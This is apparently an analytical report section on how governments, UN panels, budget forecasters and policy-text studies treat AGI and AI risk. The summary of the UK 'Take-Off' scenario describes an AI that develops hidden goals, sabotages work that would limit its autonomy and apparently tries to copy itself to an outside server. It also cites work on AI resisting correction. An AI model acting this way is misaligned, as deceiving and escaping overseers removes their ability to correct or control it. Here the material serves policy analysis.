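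China's state news agency, Xinhua, repeated the panel's warnings with no such criticism. In July, its *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio saying that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) later quoted the passage about agents that adopt goals of their own. A week before the brief came out, the Foreign Ministry had accused Dario Amodei of fearmongering. Much the same warning was apparently acceptable from a UN body that proposed no slowdown, and it probably helped that the company in the story was American.

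### The World Internet Conference report

The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing that grew out of an annual event run by China's internet regulator. Its AI committee published a report on global AI safety and governance led by two people from the safety community. Zeng, Wang and colleagues name them as Zeng Yi, the researcher whose warning about superintelligence appeared in *People's Daily*, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, the first executive director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

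The wider group of contributors includes academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia, as well as Alibaba, Tencent, China Mobile, a state television company and the website of *People's Daily*. The writing group came from Zeng's own institutes, a university attached to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the conference organiser's staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a co-lead but is not listed in the writing group. The list of credits does not give the writers the "full discretion" that the other two panels had.

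Zeng and colleagues declare in the preface that AI should serve "the common well-being and long-term safety of humanity", and they plan a section on preventing major global risks. The dangers they describe first are more ordinary: models that are hard to interpret, attacks on infrastructure, deepfakes and weak points in supply chains. They cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, which must partly reflect wider use of AI and more press coverage. They criticise countries that use export controls to gain an advantage, and they want a framework centred on the UN.

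These positions also appear in TC260's frameworks and in the *Qiushi* essay. The preface expresses the safety community's concern for humanity's long-term future, while the report's political positions are Beijing's. The two are compatible enough that neither co-lead had to give up much. The report is therefore fairly good evidence of which parts of the safety agenda a Chinese official organisation is glad to publish, but poor evidence of what Ó hÉigeartaigh would have written alone.

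### Who agrees with whom

When safety researchers write an official report that agrees with other safety researchers, the agreement shows that they had access to the process, but it is not independent support for their views. The agreement is weaker evidence the more of the writers already held those views before a government asked for the report.

Each project has at least one signatory of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk in a leading role. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, Zeng co-leads the Beijing report, and Geoffrey Hinton is one of the International report's 24 senior advisers. The Statement is vague, however, so signatures are a crude measure of views on AI risk.

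By a rough count from the affiliations that Bengio and colleagues list, eight of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 edition with Bengio worked at organisations mainly concerned with severe risks, such as Apollo Research, Forethought, Concordia AI and the French group SaferAI. Two more, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on existential risk. It argues that humanity could lose control without any machine seizing power. In its account, people keep their influence over economies, states and cultures largely because these cannot work without them. As AI replaces workers, officials and artists, those institutions would have less and less reason to serve people, and the loss of control could become irreversible.

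About three in ten of the writers had a clear tie to the community, a large share for a group that makes up a tiny part of AI research. People with rival views also took part. Kapoor was one of the writers, and the senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, his co-author on *AI as Normal Technology*, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI's economic effects to be modest. The text does not simply reproduce its writers' opinions. Two of them think the permanent disempowerment of humanity is possible, but the executive summary's section on human autonomy leaves this out and covers weaker critical thinking, excessive trust in AI and lonely users of companion apps.

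Bengio's several roles are a bigger problem. He chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice and has led both the International report and the UN panel. Two days after publishing the September brief, he was at a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, provides part of the International report's secretariat and says that several members of its community contributed to the UN report. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the International report and are members of the UN panel. If Brussels, London and New York all publish warnings about loss of control, this overlap makes them much closer to one source than to three independent ones.

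The footnotes overlap too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the International report when it sets out the evidence dilemma. It cites a 2015 MIRI paper on "corrigibility", the problem of building an AI that does not resist correction, when it writes that methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped. MIRI's argument took eleven years to get into a UN document, and the footnote does not mention the halt that MIRI now wants. A claim can come from the safety community and still be right. For years hardly anyone else studied whether models would deceive their testers, so a panel had few other sources on the subject.

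Defenders of the panels can reply that governments chose these people freely. Bengio's views were public before Britain appointed him, and British ministers kept him on for a second full edition after renaming their safety institute and shifting its focus towards security. Guterres included him in the proposed membership of the UN panel, and 117 governments voted for the list. A government that thought the safety community's fears absurd would presumably have chosen someone else or let the project lapse.

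That reply shows that many governments think the subject deserves a serious hearing, which few did in 2022. It shows less about what they believe, because a government commits itself to very little by commissioning a report whose first page states that the findings are not the government's. Vaishnaw's foreword in February 2026 described safety and security as critical priorities, but a few weeks later India hosted the summit whose declaration contained neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". The US government, which has the most influence over frontier developers, is not among those named as nominating an expert to the first panel, and it voted against appointing the second.

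Stronger evidence would be a government adopting a panel's wording in a text it negotiates and signs. The one possible case is the Paris Call of November 2026, which asks for tests of "model misalignment, including loss of control". It came seven weeks after the UN panel published a brief with both ideas in its title. French officials may have got the phrase from the brief, but they could equally have got it from the news, the companies that signed the Call, or Bengio.

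## Official economic forecasts and scenarios

Government budget forecasters have less room to be vague than scientific panels do. A panel can call loss of control possible without giving odds, and ministries can carry on as before. Forecasters must give figures for growth, productivity and employment over the next decade, which legislators use to plan taxes, pensions and borrowing. Even when forecasters never mention AGI, their figures fit some dates for its arrival much better than others.

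The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares forecasts for the US Congress, expects Social Security's retirement fund to run out of reserves in 2032, according to AEI, a conservative think tank. That date would change if AI made the country much richer by then or put millions of payroll taxpayers out of work.

Officials have also published scenarios that describe AGI openly, and some include a date and a catastrophe. Scenarios are not binding, so they contain the plainest official language about AGI, while the numbers governments use for planning are in other documents.

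### A tenth of a point a year

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed in its February 2026 outlook that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points to output growth each year (Reuters, in Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says*, 2026). That would make the economy 1% larger in 2036 than it would have been without AI. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO described AI as an "offsetting factor" in a forecast that also halved expected population growth, to 0.3% a year.

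CBO expects productivity to grow faster as generative AI "is more widely adopted", while an ageing population holds back the labour supply. In a January text, CBO (2026) also lists the adoption of generative AI among the factors supporting growth in 2027 and 2028. Both passages are about businesses adopting a kind of technology that already exists. The text of CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) does not mention AI.

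The slides still show when CBO expects economic changes to happen. CBO projects that real growth will average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. Potential growth, the fastest the economy can sustain, falls from 2.1% a year up to 2030 to 1.8% a year afterwards because productivity grows more slowly. Unemployment settles at 4.2% in 2032. The share of adults working or looking for work falls slightly, from 62.5% to 61.9%, which CBO attributes to changes in the make-up of the population. A forecaster who expected AI to do most office work by 2030 would project faster productivity growth in the 2030s and would probably discuss the effect on unemployment.

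CBO used economic developments up to 3 December 2025, so the forecast came before the advances of summer and autumn 2026.

### Scenarios with AGI in them

The IMF's magazine published an early set of scenarios in December 2023. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) asked economic policymakers to prepare for three futures. In one, AI automates some tasks and people move into more productive jobs, as they have since the industrial revolution. In the other two, AI learns to do every task that people do for pay, within twenty years in one case and five in the other. The outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how complex a task the human brain can handle. Without a limit, workers can keep moving to harder tasks as machines take over the easier ones, but with one, machines eventually reach it and no harder tasks remain for workers to move to.

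Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, gave each scenario a probability of more than 10%. In his baseline scenario, AGI would arrive after twenty years, in about 2043, which is close to what much of the AI safety community expected in 2022.

In the model behind the article, output grows rapidly in both AGI futures because machines replace scarce workers, so a labour shortage no longer limits production. The same replacement makes wages collapse as AGI gets close, after an initial rise. Korinek therefore argued that governments should be able to compensate workers out of the gains. The model leaves out regulation, chip shortages, and the possibility that people will want to keep human priests and judges.

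Two years later Korinek helped to organise an IMF workshop where about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts worked through two scenarios (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*). In both, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years, and by the early 2030s it can do most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios differ only in how quickly people adopt it. In "baseline diffusion", licensing rules, job protection and public hostility slow adoption, and in 2027 investors begin to doubt the AI companies' promises. In "runaway diffusion", robots build more robots and some firms have no employees.

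The participants expected faster growth in both scenarios, especially under runaway diffusion, but gave no figures. They worried most about the transition. Income tax receipts would fall with wages just as more people needed support, so they discussed taxing capital and monopoly profits more heavily and separating welfare from employment. They also warned that banks could suffer if displaced workers stopped repaying their loans.

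The five-year date came from the heads of leading AI companies. The organisers called it "significantly faster than what is embedded in median economic forecasts" and used it to prepare for events outside the normal range. The IMF staff made clear that they were using the date as a stress test, whereas Ursula von der Leyen had presented a date from similar executives as a forecast. The staff published the note as their own views, not the IMF's.

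The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026) describes four paths on which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, problem solving and robotic intelligence, where 5 is roughly human level. One variant of the accelerating path is AGI, defined as a 5 on all nine. Another is superintelligence, which scores 5 on the two physical abilities and above 5 on the rest. Most of the experts consulted for the paper expected 2030 to look like the slowing or continuing paths. Some thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, and others doubted that AI would reach human level even over several decades. The paper covers only AI's capabilities, with no results for growth or wages, and gives no probabilities.

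The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates a set that officials drew up in 2023. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wants departments to use its five scenarios as "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking". Officials scored six uncertainties from 1 to 5, including capability, security and labour displacement, and combined the scores into scenarios. Even the lowest capability score means AI that is "substantially more capable" than in 2026, whereas four months earlier the OECD had treated a plateau as plausible.

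In the fifth story, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, after automated AI research sets off rapid recursive improvement. The leading system developed hidden goals during training. It sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and a leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. Officials dismiss the warnings because they are in an arms race with China, and the most extreme outcome is "an existential threat".

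Take-Off is close to the AI Futures group's *AI 2027*, but it carries the chief scientific adviser's name. It gives a date, a mechanism and a severity, and none of the leaders' speeches gave all three. It deliberately leaves out any British government response, so that departments can test their own plans against it. The Government Office for Science ruled out estimating likelihoods and wrote on the first page that the document is not a statement of policy. A department can therefore use Take-Off in a workshop without anyone in government having said that it is likely.

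| Scenario | What AI can do, and when | Growth | Jobs and wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korinek, business as usual | Automates some cognitive work | Past trend continues | Wages keep rising |
| Korinek, AGI in 20 years | Every work task by about 2043 | Much faster | Wages rise, then collapse near AGI |
| Korinek, AGI in five years | The same by about 2028 | Much faster | The same, sooner |
| Hobbs and colleagues, Progress Accelerates | Equals or beats people at most or all cognitive tasks by 2030 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
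| Barhoumi and colleagues, baseline diffusion | Expert level within five years, slow adoption | Higher, uneven between industries | Young workers most at risk |
| Barhoumi and colleagues, runaway diffusion | The same, rapid adoption | Higher still | Widespread displacement |
| UK, Slow Burn | Still weaker than people at key cognitive tasks in 2030 | Minimal gain | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles |
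| UK, Open Frontier | The same | Modest gain | Heavy layoffs in a few sectors |
| UK, Augmented Growth | Average human level at most cognitive tasks by 2030 | Up to a third over the 2030s | Stable unemployment, rising real wages |
| UK, Transformation Economy | The same, from 2029 | Gains almost cancelled in Britain | Recession-level unemployment |
| UK, Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | Like the post-war boom | Unemployment above recession levels |

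Korinek is the only one of these writers to give odds. The safety community contributed to all four sets of scenarios. Korinek led work on the economics of AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in that community. The IMF workshop's scenarios came partly from the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with sharing AI's gains. The OECD interviewed Yoshua Bengio, and Britain's AI Security Institute worked on the UK set. The scenarios therefore warrant the same caution as the scientific panels' reports.

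### Compounding the difference

Small differences in growth rates add up, so the clearest way to compare a forecast with a scenario is by the size of the economy at the end of each. If American output in 2026 is set at 100, ten years of growth at CBO's 1.8% brings it to 119.5. Without the 0.1 percentage points that CBO includes for AI, growth would be 1.7% and output would reach 118.4. The difference is the 1% of output that CBO attributes to AI.

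Augmented Growth is the natural scenario for comparison because it has AI matching an average person at most cognitive tasks by 2030, which is AGI in the ordinary sense. According to the UK paper, the economy "could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s", or 2.9% a year. The comparison assumes that the United States grows as CBO expects until 2030 and at 2.9% a year from 2031.

One of the definitions of AGI that Sarma and colleagues collected requires a tenfold acceleration in growth, which is a much stronger assumption. Starting from 1.8% a year, that would mean growth of 18%.

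| Path | Growth a year | Output in 2036 (2026 = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBO without its AI gain | 1.7% | 118.4 |
| CBO's forecast | 1.8% | 119.5 |
| AGI around 2030, Augmented Growth | 1.8%, then 2.9% | 127.5 |
| AGI around 2030, tenfold growth | 1.8%, then 18% | 290 |

On the Augmented Growth path, output in 2036 is 6.7% above CBO's forecast. The difference is about $2.5 trillion a year at 2026 prices, compared with less than $400 billion for the entire gain CBO attributes to AI. On the tenfold path, the economy is almost two and a half times the size CBO expects.

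By the same arithmetic, CBO's number, read literally, implies that AGI will start to raise growth in 2036 or later. This assumes that AI adds nothing to growth until AGI arrives. If growth then jumps to the Augmented Growth rate, the jump would have to come in early 2036, about ten months before the end of the year, for AI to have added just 1% to output by the end of 2036. With tenfold growth, it would have to come in December 2036.

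The 2.9% is only a rough guide for the United States, because it is the top of the UK range and describes Britain, whose economy has recently grown more slowly than America's. The same boom might therefore add more in the United States. Even in Take-Off, growth only matches the post-war boom, which was around 3% a year in Britain, although the scenario allows that growth could become unprecedented during the 2030s. Take-Off evidently assumes that factories, laws and clinical trials will hold the economy back for a while even when AI is better than any expert. Many people in the safety community expect much faster growth.

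### What the implied date leaves out

Two forecasters who agree about AGI can still publish different numbers if one reports the average of possible futures and the other reports the median. If CBO's 1% were an average of all futures, weighted by likelihood, CBO could be giving the Augmented Growth path at most a 13% chance, even if it expected AI to add nothing in every other future. For the tenfold path, the maximum would be 0.7%. That would be strong evidence that CBO thinks such a boom very unlikely in that period.

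The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. That middle depends on how likely a boom is but hardly at all on how big it would be, so CBO's staff could believe explosive growth had a 5% or 10% chance and still publish almost the same forecast. The forecast is also compatible with the Forecasting Research Institute panel's estimate of a one-in-four chance that its demanding version of AGI arrives by 2039.

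CBO also estimates a two-thirds chance that nominal growth, which includes inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. The middle of that range is 3.9%. If inflation stayed as forecast, a boom from 2031 like the one in Augmented Growth, the British government's optimistic AGI scenario, would raise the average to about 4.5%, well inside the range. The tenfold path, the kind of economic explosion that some forecasters have in mind, would be far outside it.

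Growth can also be a poor guide to how capable AI is. In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI is as capable as in Augmented Growth, but in Britain falling wages cut consumer spending, profits go to American companies, and the gains almost disappear. A British forecaster who was certain of AGI in 2029 could therefore project weak growth. Growth is a better guide in the United States, where most of those companies pay their shareholders and staff. Forecasts that cover more than growth are also more informative. For example, unemployment is at recession levels in Transformation Economy but 4.2% in CBO's forecast. CBO's figures look most like Slow Burn, in which AI progress slows after 2028 and adoption stays cautious.

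A high growth forecast can also mislead. AEI compares CBO's 1.8% growth forecast with the Trump administration's 3.0%. Growth of 3.0% would leave output higher after ten years than the AGI path in Augmented Growth. The administration cites AI's productivity gains, notably when it argues for lower interest rates, but Trump's first budget, in 2017, also projected growth rising to 3%, long before ChatGPT. Presidents like high forecasts because they make tax cuts look affordable. CBO's forecast is better evidence because the agency has no such incentive to forecast high growth.

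### The reasons forecasters give

Officials most often cite slow adoption as the reason, and CBO's wording points to it. Barhoumi and colleagues explain why it matters so much. When a job has several necessary steps, speeding up some of them helps only until the others become the bottleneck. If AI did half of everybody's work instantly and at no cost, the other half would still take as long, so output per worker could at most double. Doubling over twenty years is growth of 3.5% a year, which is fast but far from explosive. The workshop's participants also listed energy supply, regulation, legal liability and managers' distrust of the models.

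The counterargument is that AI might also do the remaining half. Barhoumi and colleagues say that the share of tasks AI can automate matters more for growth than how well it does each one, and they take automated AI research seriously as a source of feedback. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible but not inevitable, because each discovery may be harder than the last and people still have to check the results. IMF staff rarely discuss the subject, and here they treat it as an open question in growth theory.

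Forecasters' mandates are a second reason. CBO has to project what would happen if tax and spending laws generally stayed the same. That rule suits an ordinary decade, but it would make little sense in one where AI displaced a large share of the workforce, since Congress would surely respond. CBO can publish alternatives, and did in April. The four scenarios in CBO (2026) all widen the total deficit for 2027 to 2036, by between $166 billion and $379 billion. The largest increase equals 1.6% of the $24.4 trillion deficit that CBO already expects.

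None of the institutions gives disbelief in AGI as its reason for publishing no odds. Hobbs and colleagues report that some of their experts were sceptical, but conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any path. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty, a position its officials could hold whether or not they think AGI is near. It remains possible that the institutions privately consider AGI a fantasy, since they would have published the same documents if they did.

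Interest rates provide a rough outside check on official forecasts. People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or to be killed by AI, have less reason to save now, so either belief should push up interest rates. Barhoumi and colleagues wrote that real interest rates gave little sign that markets expected extremely rapid growth soon. CBO's forecast was thus in line with investors' behaviour around the end of 2025. That is some evidence against the fastest timelines, but traders cannot profit from correctly predicting extinction, and investors had as little warning as CBO did of what happened in 2026.

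Much of the work to connect the two kinds of document is happening outside government. In July, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) modelled the American budget under four AI scenarios, which range from broad productivity gains to large and permanent job losses. Douglas Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square, a news service, that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with what AI would do to taxes and spending, even while its members debated AI safety. It is uncertain whether AI would help or hurt the budget. AEI notes that a larger gain from AI would improve the budget outlook, but the participants in the IMF workshop expected taxable wages to shrink.

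Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments plan for AGI as they plan for a war over Taiwan, which defence ministries prepare for without agreeing on how likely it is. They also propose that planners reassess when certain triggers are met, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or doing more than half of AI research. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that by February 2026 AI could complete software tasks of about twelve hours with a 50% success rate, up from four minutes in March 2024. A budget office that adopted the first trigger might have to reconsider its forecast within a year or two.

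## Studies that count words and code documents

Laws, speeches and strategies are harder to compare than forecasts because they mostly don't contain numbers, and a reader who studies a few dozen of them closely may unintentionally pick the most striking ones. To reduce this risk, some researchers collect many texts of one kind and count words or sort passages into categories. They cover far more governments than a close reader can, but they have learned little about AGI because few of them looked for it and the term is hard to count.

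### Counting one phrase

To find out whether governments discuss artificial general intelligence more than they used to, a researcher first chooses a corpus, the set of texts to search, such as every national AI strategy or every speech in one parliament. The researcher then lists search terms, including the full phrase, the abbreviation "AGI", equivalents in other languages, and perhaps related terms such as "superintelligence". A program finds the matches, and the researcher divides their number by the number of words or documents, because larger corpora tend to contain more matches. Someone then reads the passages around the matches and codes each one, for instance as a warning, an ambition or a dismissal.

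A second person should code some of the same passages without seeing the first person's answers. The percentage of passages on which they agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Two people who each ticked "not a warning" at random 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of passages without reading any. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Kappa would be about 0 for the two people ticking at random, and it is 1 for perfect agreement.

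British ministers have used the phrase since 2021. In December 2025 two of them opened their written answers to questions about superintelligence with the same sentence. They acknowledged considerable debate about AGI and superintelligence, but said "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, has both the answer of 3 December, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the answer of 17 December. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that people still disputed the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

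The table puts these alongside four other texts. They are a demonstration, picked by hand, and not a sample.

| Date | Text | Match | What the speaker or writer did with the term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2021 | UK National AI Strategy | AGI | Took the risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously |
| 3 December 2025 | UK written answer | AGI, superintelligence | Took the possibility seriously |
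| 17 December 2025 | UK written answer | AGI, superintelligence | Repeated the same sentence |
| January 2026 | UK minister in the Lords | Superintelligence | Called its definition and achievability disputed |
| February 2026 | Conservative peer in the Lords | AGI, singularity | Put it off to the 2040s, "if at all" |
| 2026 | China's 15th Five-Year Plan | *Tongyong* AI | Encouraged exploring it, whatever it means |
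| September 2026 | US executive order | Super intelligence | Gave all AI a new name |

There was one match in 2021 and six in ten months of 2025 and 2026, but little of that rise reflects a change in the British government's views. It already took the risk of AGI seriously in 2021, as it did the possibility of AGI in 2025. The later answers do mention superintelligence and describe the work of the AI Security Institute, which didn't exist in 2021, but the institute is better evidence of change than the extra matches.

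### Where the count goes wrong

Whether a search of Chinese plans in English translation finds AGI depends on how the translator rendered *tongyong*. Translation software can introduce worse errors. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) used it to translate Cyprus's strategy for *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*. The software translated "artificial intelligence" correctly but rendered the abbreviation as "TN", from the Greek, throughout. They caught the error because two of them read every translated text. A program counting "AI" in the translation would have found almost no uses of the term.

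Searches for the usual terms can also miss speakers who describe superintelligence without naming it. Representative Brad Sherman, for example, expects to see "new species possessing intelligence which surpasses our own", according to *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Since Trump's renaming order, federal agencies have used "super intelligence" for ordinary software. A count of the term in federal documents would therefore jump in October 2026, and the size of the jump would mostly reflect how promptly agencies obeyed. Researchers can correct for this only by ending the series on the day of the order or by reading every later match to see what it refers to.

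Some speakers mention AGI only to set it aside. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026), Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative peer, said most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". He treated AGI and the singularity as the same thing, then moved on to the global competition Britain faces now. A simple word count would class him as a politician worried about the singularity. A coder who read the passage would probably mark it as a dismissal, which is fairer but leaves out that his date is earlier than 2050, the median expert's answer on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

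A program can just as easily make the opposite error and code a statement as doubtful when the speaker has no such doubt. If it treated "very far from" as a sign of doubt, it would misclassify Representative Don Beyer, who said "We're very far from artificial general intelligence" while mimicking people in the industry whose reassurances he rejects.

A word count of a committee hearing mixes the legislators' views with those of witnesses, who may work for AI companies or campaign against them. Legislators also sometimes adopt a witness's vocabulary on the spot. At a House hearing in 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda told a witness that his testimony had made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now", as quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) codes six US Senate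 hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, which contain 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. It codes whole statements, usually about three lines long, because single words do not reveal a theme.

### The finding that no government mentions AGI

The study with the most relevant question also has the most serious problems with its corpus. In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, a working paper from the Athens University of Economics and Business, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) examined official documents from eleven countries, the EU and several other international organisations. They concluded that AGI appeared in none of the countries' documents. They suggested that lawmakers might think existing laws are adequate, or that special laws can wait until somebody builds AGI.

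They built their frequency table from ten words, including "risk", "safe", "privacy" and "ethic", but not AGI. They do not describe how they searched for AGI or report that a second person checked the results.

Koundouri and colleagues' list of "legal documents" mixes binding law with other kinds of text. It includes the EU's AI Act and several Chinese regulations, but also a South African policy framework, voluntary Australian guidance, a paper explaining a Canadian bill that Parliament never passed, and India's Information Technology Act of 2000. The Indian act does not mention AGI, but a law that old is no evidence of India's current position on it. The British result also depends on the choice of documents. They used the growth plan of January 2025 and a House of Lords bill, but left out the 2021 strategy, in which ministers mention AGI by name. For the United States they used two memos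 on how federal agencies should use and buy AI, so the US-China commission's proposal for a race to AGI was not counted.

The claim also looks doubtful within the corpus, which includes Russia's 2019 decree on AI. The decree discusses a universal or "strong" AI that could solve varied problems as a human does, which is AGI by another name.

The percentages can also mislead because the documents differ in length and type. "Risk" makes up 0.885% of the words in the Australian documents and 0.046% in the Chinese ones, but this nineteenfold difference is weak evidence of a difference in concern. Every figure in the Chinese row is a multiple of about 0.046%, or one word in a text of about 2,150, so the Chinese figure probably reflects one use of "risk" in one short regulation. Australia's documents include a guide to managing AI risks, which is bound to repeat the word.

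Koundouri and colleagues also counted academic papers, finding 1,639 on AI law and 1,015 on AGI. The number on law was growing faster, which gave them hope that governments could cope with AGI. That doesn't follow, because a large literature on bias or copyright wouldn't prepare a ministry for superintelligence.

The paper's main finding is still roughly right about binding law, but it is wrong about governments in general. The EU's AI Act does not name AGI, and the one American statute known to name it came seven months after the paper.

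### What national strategies emphasise

The best baseline from before ChatGPT is Evjen (2018), *Shaping the future*, a master's thesis at the University of Oslo. Evjen compared the proposed AI strategies of Finland and Norway and conducted nine interviews to find out how policymakers saw AGI and its long-term consequences, interpreting the material rather than counting words. The thesis advises policymakers to consider how people develop AI as well as how they use it, choose their words about its risks carefully, be humble about uncertain dangers, and involve social scientists and future generations in the planning.

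A student asked Nordic officials about AGI in 2018, and in May 2025 the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public advisory body, took up the question itself. Its *Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a project, running until October 2026, on what AGI could mean for Norway. The board justified the project by saying that rapid advances in generative AI were bringing human-level systems closer. An advisory body has less authority than a ministry, but this is a real change in one of the two countries Evjen studied. Koundouri and colleagues also finished their paper in May 2025, but they counted Norway as silent on AGI because they had used its 2020 strategy.

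Bucher and colleagues studied the same early period across Europe, using 22 strategies from 21 countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020 and totalling 1,068 pages. They first mapped what each strategy contained, such as definitions, threats and goals. Then they coded passages that appealed to emotions, moving back and forth between the texts and theories of emotion, and grouped the results into three broad narratives. One attaches values such as fairness to AI, another ties AI to national pride and daily life, and the third sets fear against hope to create urgency.

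Their main examples express a fear of losing a race. The Belgian authors describe a technology that could free people for family and creativity, then warn that Belgium is "at risk of falling behind". A policy adviser told Bucher and colleagues that one country's president had imposed the rhetoric for fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution. Another adviser complained of media "hysteria" about AI, which the strategy was partly meant to calm. Drafters with that aim have a reason to leave out superintelligence, whatever they privately think of it.

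Their checks suit interpretation better than measurement, and they reported no kappa, a statistic for agreement between coders. One of the three researchers had observed three drafting committees for six months, and the team interviewed three policy experts to test its interpretations. They also ran software that scores words as positive or negative and as calm or exciting, which can locate emotional passages but can't distinguish fear of China's lead from fear of AI itself.

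After 2022 the emphasis on development continued, at least in Africa. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union. They also read AI strategies or frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union, though elsewhere they say twelve countries. They rejected automated methods because the texts were too few and too varied.

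Iluobe and Selvan rated all fourteen strategies high on development. On safety, they rated Nigeria and Morocco high, five others medium-high, South Africa medium and six low. The risks governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cyberattacks and lost jobs, which Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" risks. They found little discussion of "structural" risks, such as concentrated power or advanced systems with the wrong goals.

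That result depends partly on how they defined structural risk. Their definition includes the concentration of AI power in a few companies, but they present the concerns about data colonialism and the power of platforms in Kenya's strategy as proximate. Another coder could reasonably have called these structural, and they don't report having had a second coder. They also thank people at an effective altruism conference for ideas, and some of their structural category comes from the safety community's list of worries. The subject is indeed missing, but they measured governments against that community's priorities. Two months after they published, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the Nordic appeal for mandatory testing of frontier models, which would have been hard to predict from their countries' strategies.

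A government's rating can also depend on which document is rated. Iluobe and Selvan rate Ethiopia medium-high on safety in its strategy and low in its speeches. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate) and used a program to sort the countries into four clusters. The 2025 AI Action Plan puts the United States in a growth-oriented cluster with Brazil and Bangladesh. They write that the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put it in a different cluster.

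Antoine and Chalmers say this is part of their point, since governments write strategies for particular purposes at particular moments. But it limits what the clusters can show, because a change of cluster between two years may reflect a change of policy or merely of genre. None of the eight themes is catastrophic risk, so a warning about extinction would presumably raise a strategy's score on ethics or regulation, as would a warning about biased hiring. China shares a cluster with India and Japan, which is some evidence against the idea of a Chinese bloc but doesn't show how any of the three regards loss of control.

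The most promising design is in Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper from the University of Melbourne on strategies from 86 countries between 2017 and 2026. Zhumadilov borrows the political scientist Robert Entman's definition of a frame, which combines a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Language models extract these frames from each strategy, people check them, and Zhumadilov then measures how much emphasis each one gets. This comes close to covering three of the five questions, those on mechanism, severity and policy consequence. In the preliminary results, governments mix several frames and most often emphasise building capacity. Worries about sovereignty and dependence on foreigners are concentrated among poorer countries and middle powers.

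### Parliaments and Congress

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) uses the largest corpus, 1,514,950 speeches from 33 parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search with multilingual lists of terms for AI and automation found 19,411 candidate speeches. A language model, which was not given the speaker's party, then identified 5,317 of these that linked AI to work.

Their checks are the most thorough of any study here. On 538 speeches coded by a person, the model classified relevance correctly 97.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.947. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and kappa fell to 0.679. That is still substantial agreement, but the drop shows how much reliability figures depend on which passages researchers test.

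AI's share of speeches rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Of the mentions of proposed responses, 55.2% were about investment and adoption, 21.8% about regulation or restriction, 20.6% about training and 2.3% about compensating workers. Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology, country and year. Governments' own texts are therefore probably more positive about AI than parliamentary speeches as a whole.

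Chueri and Törnberg did not count AGI. Some of the growth may come from speeches about superintelligence, but most of the identified growth was in speeches about jobs.

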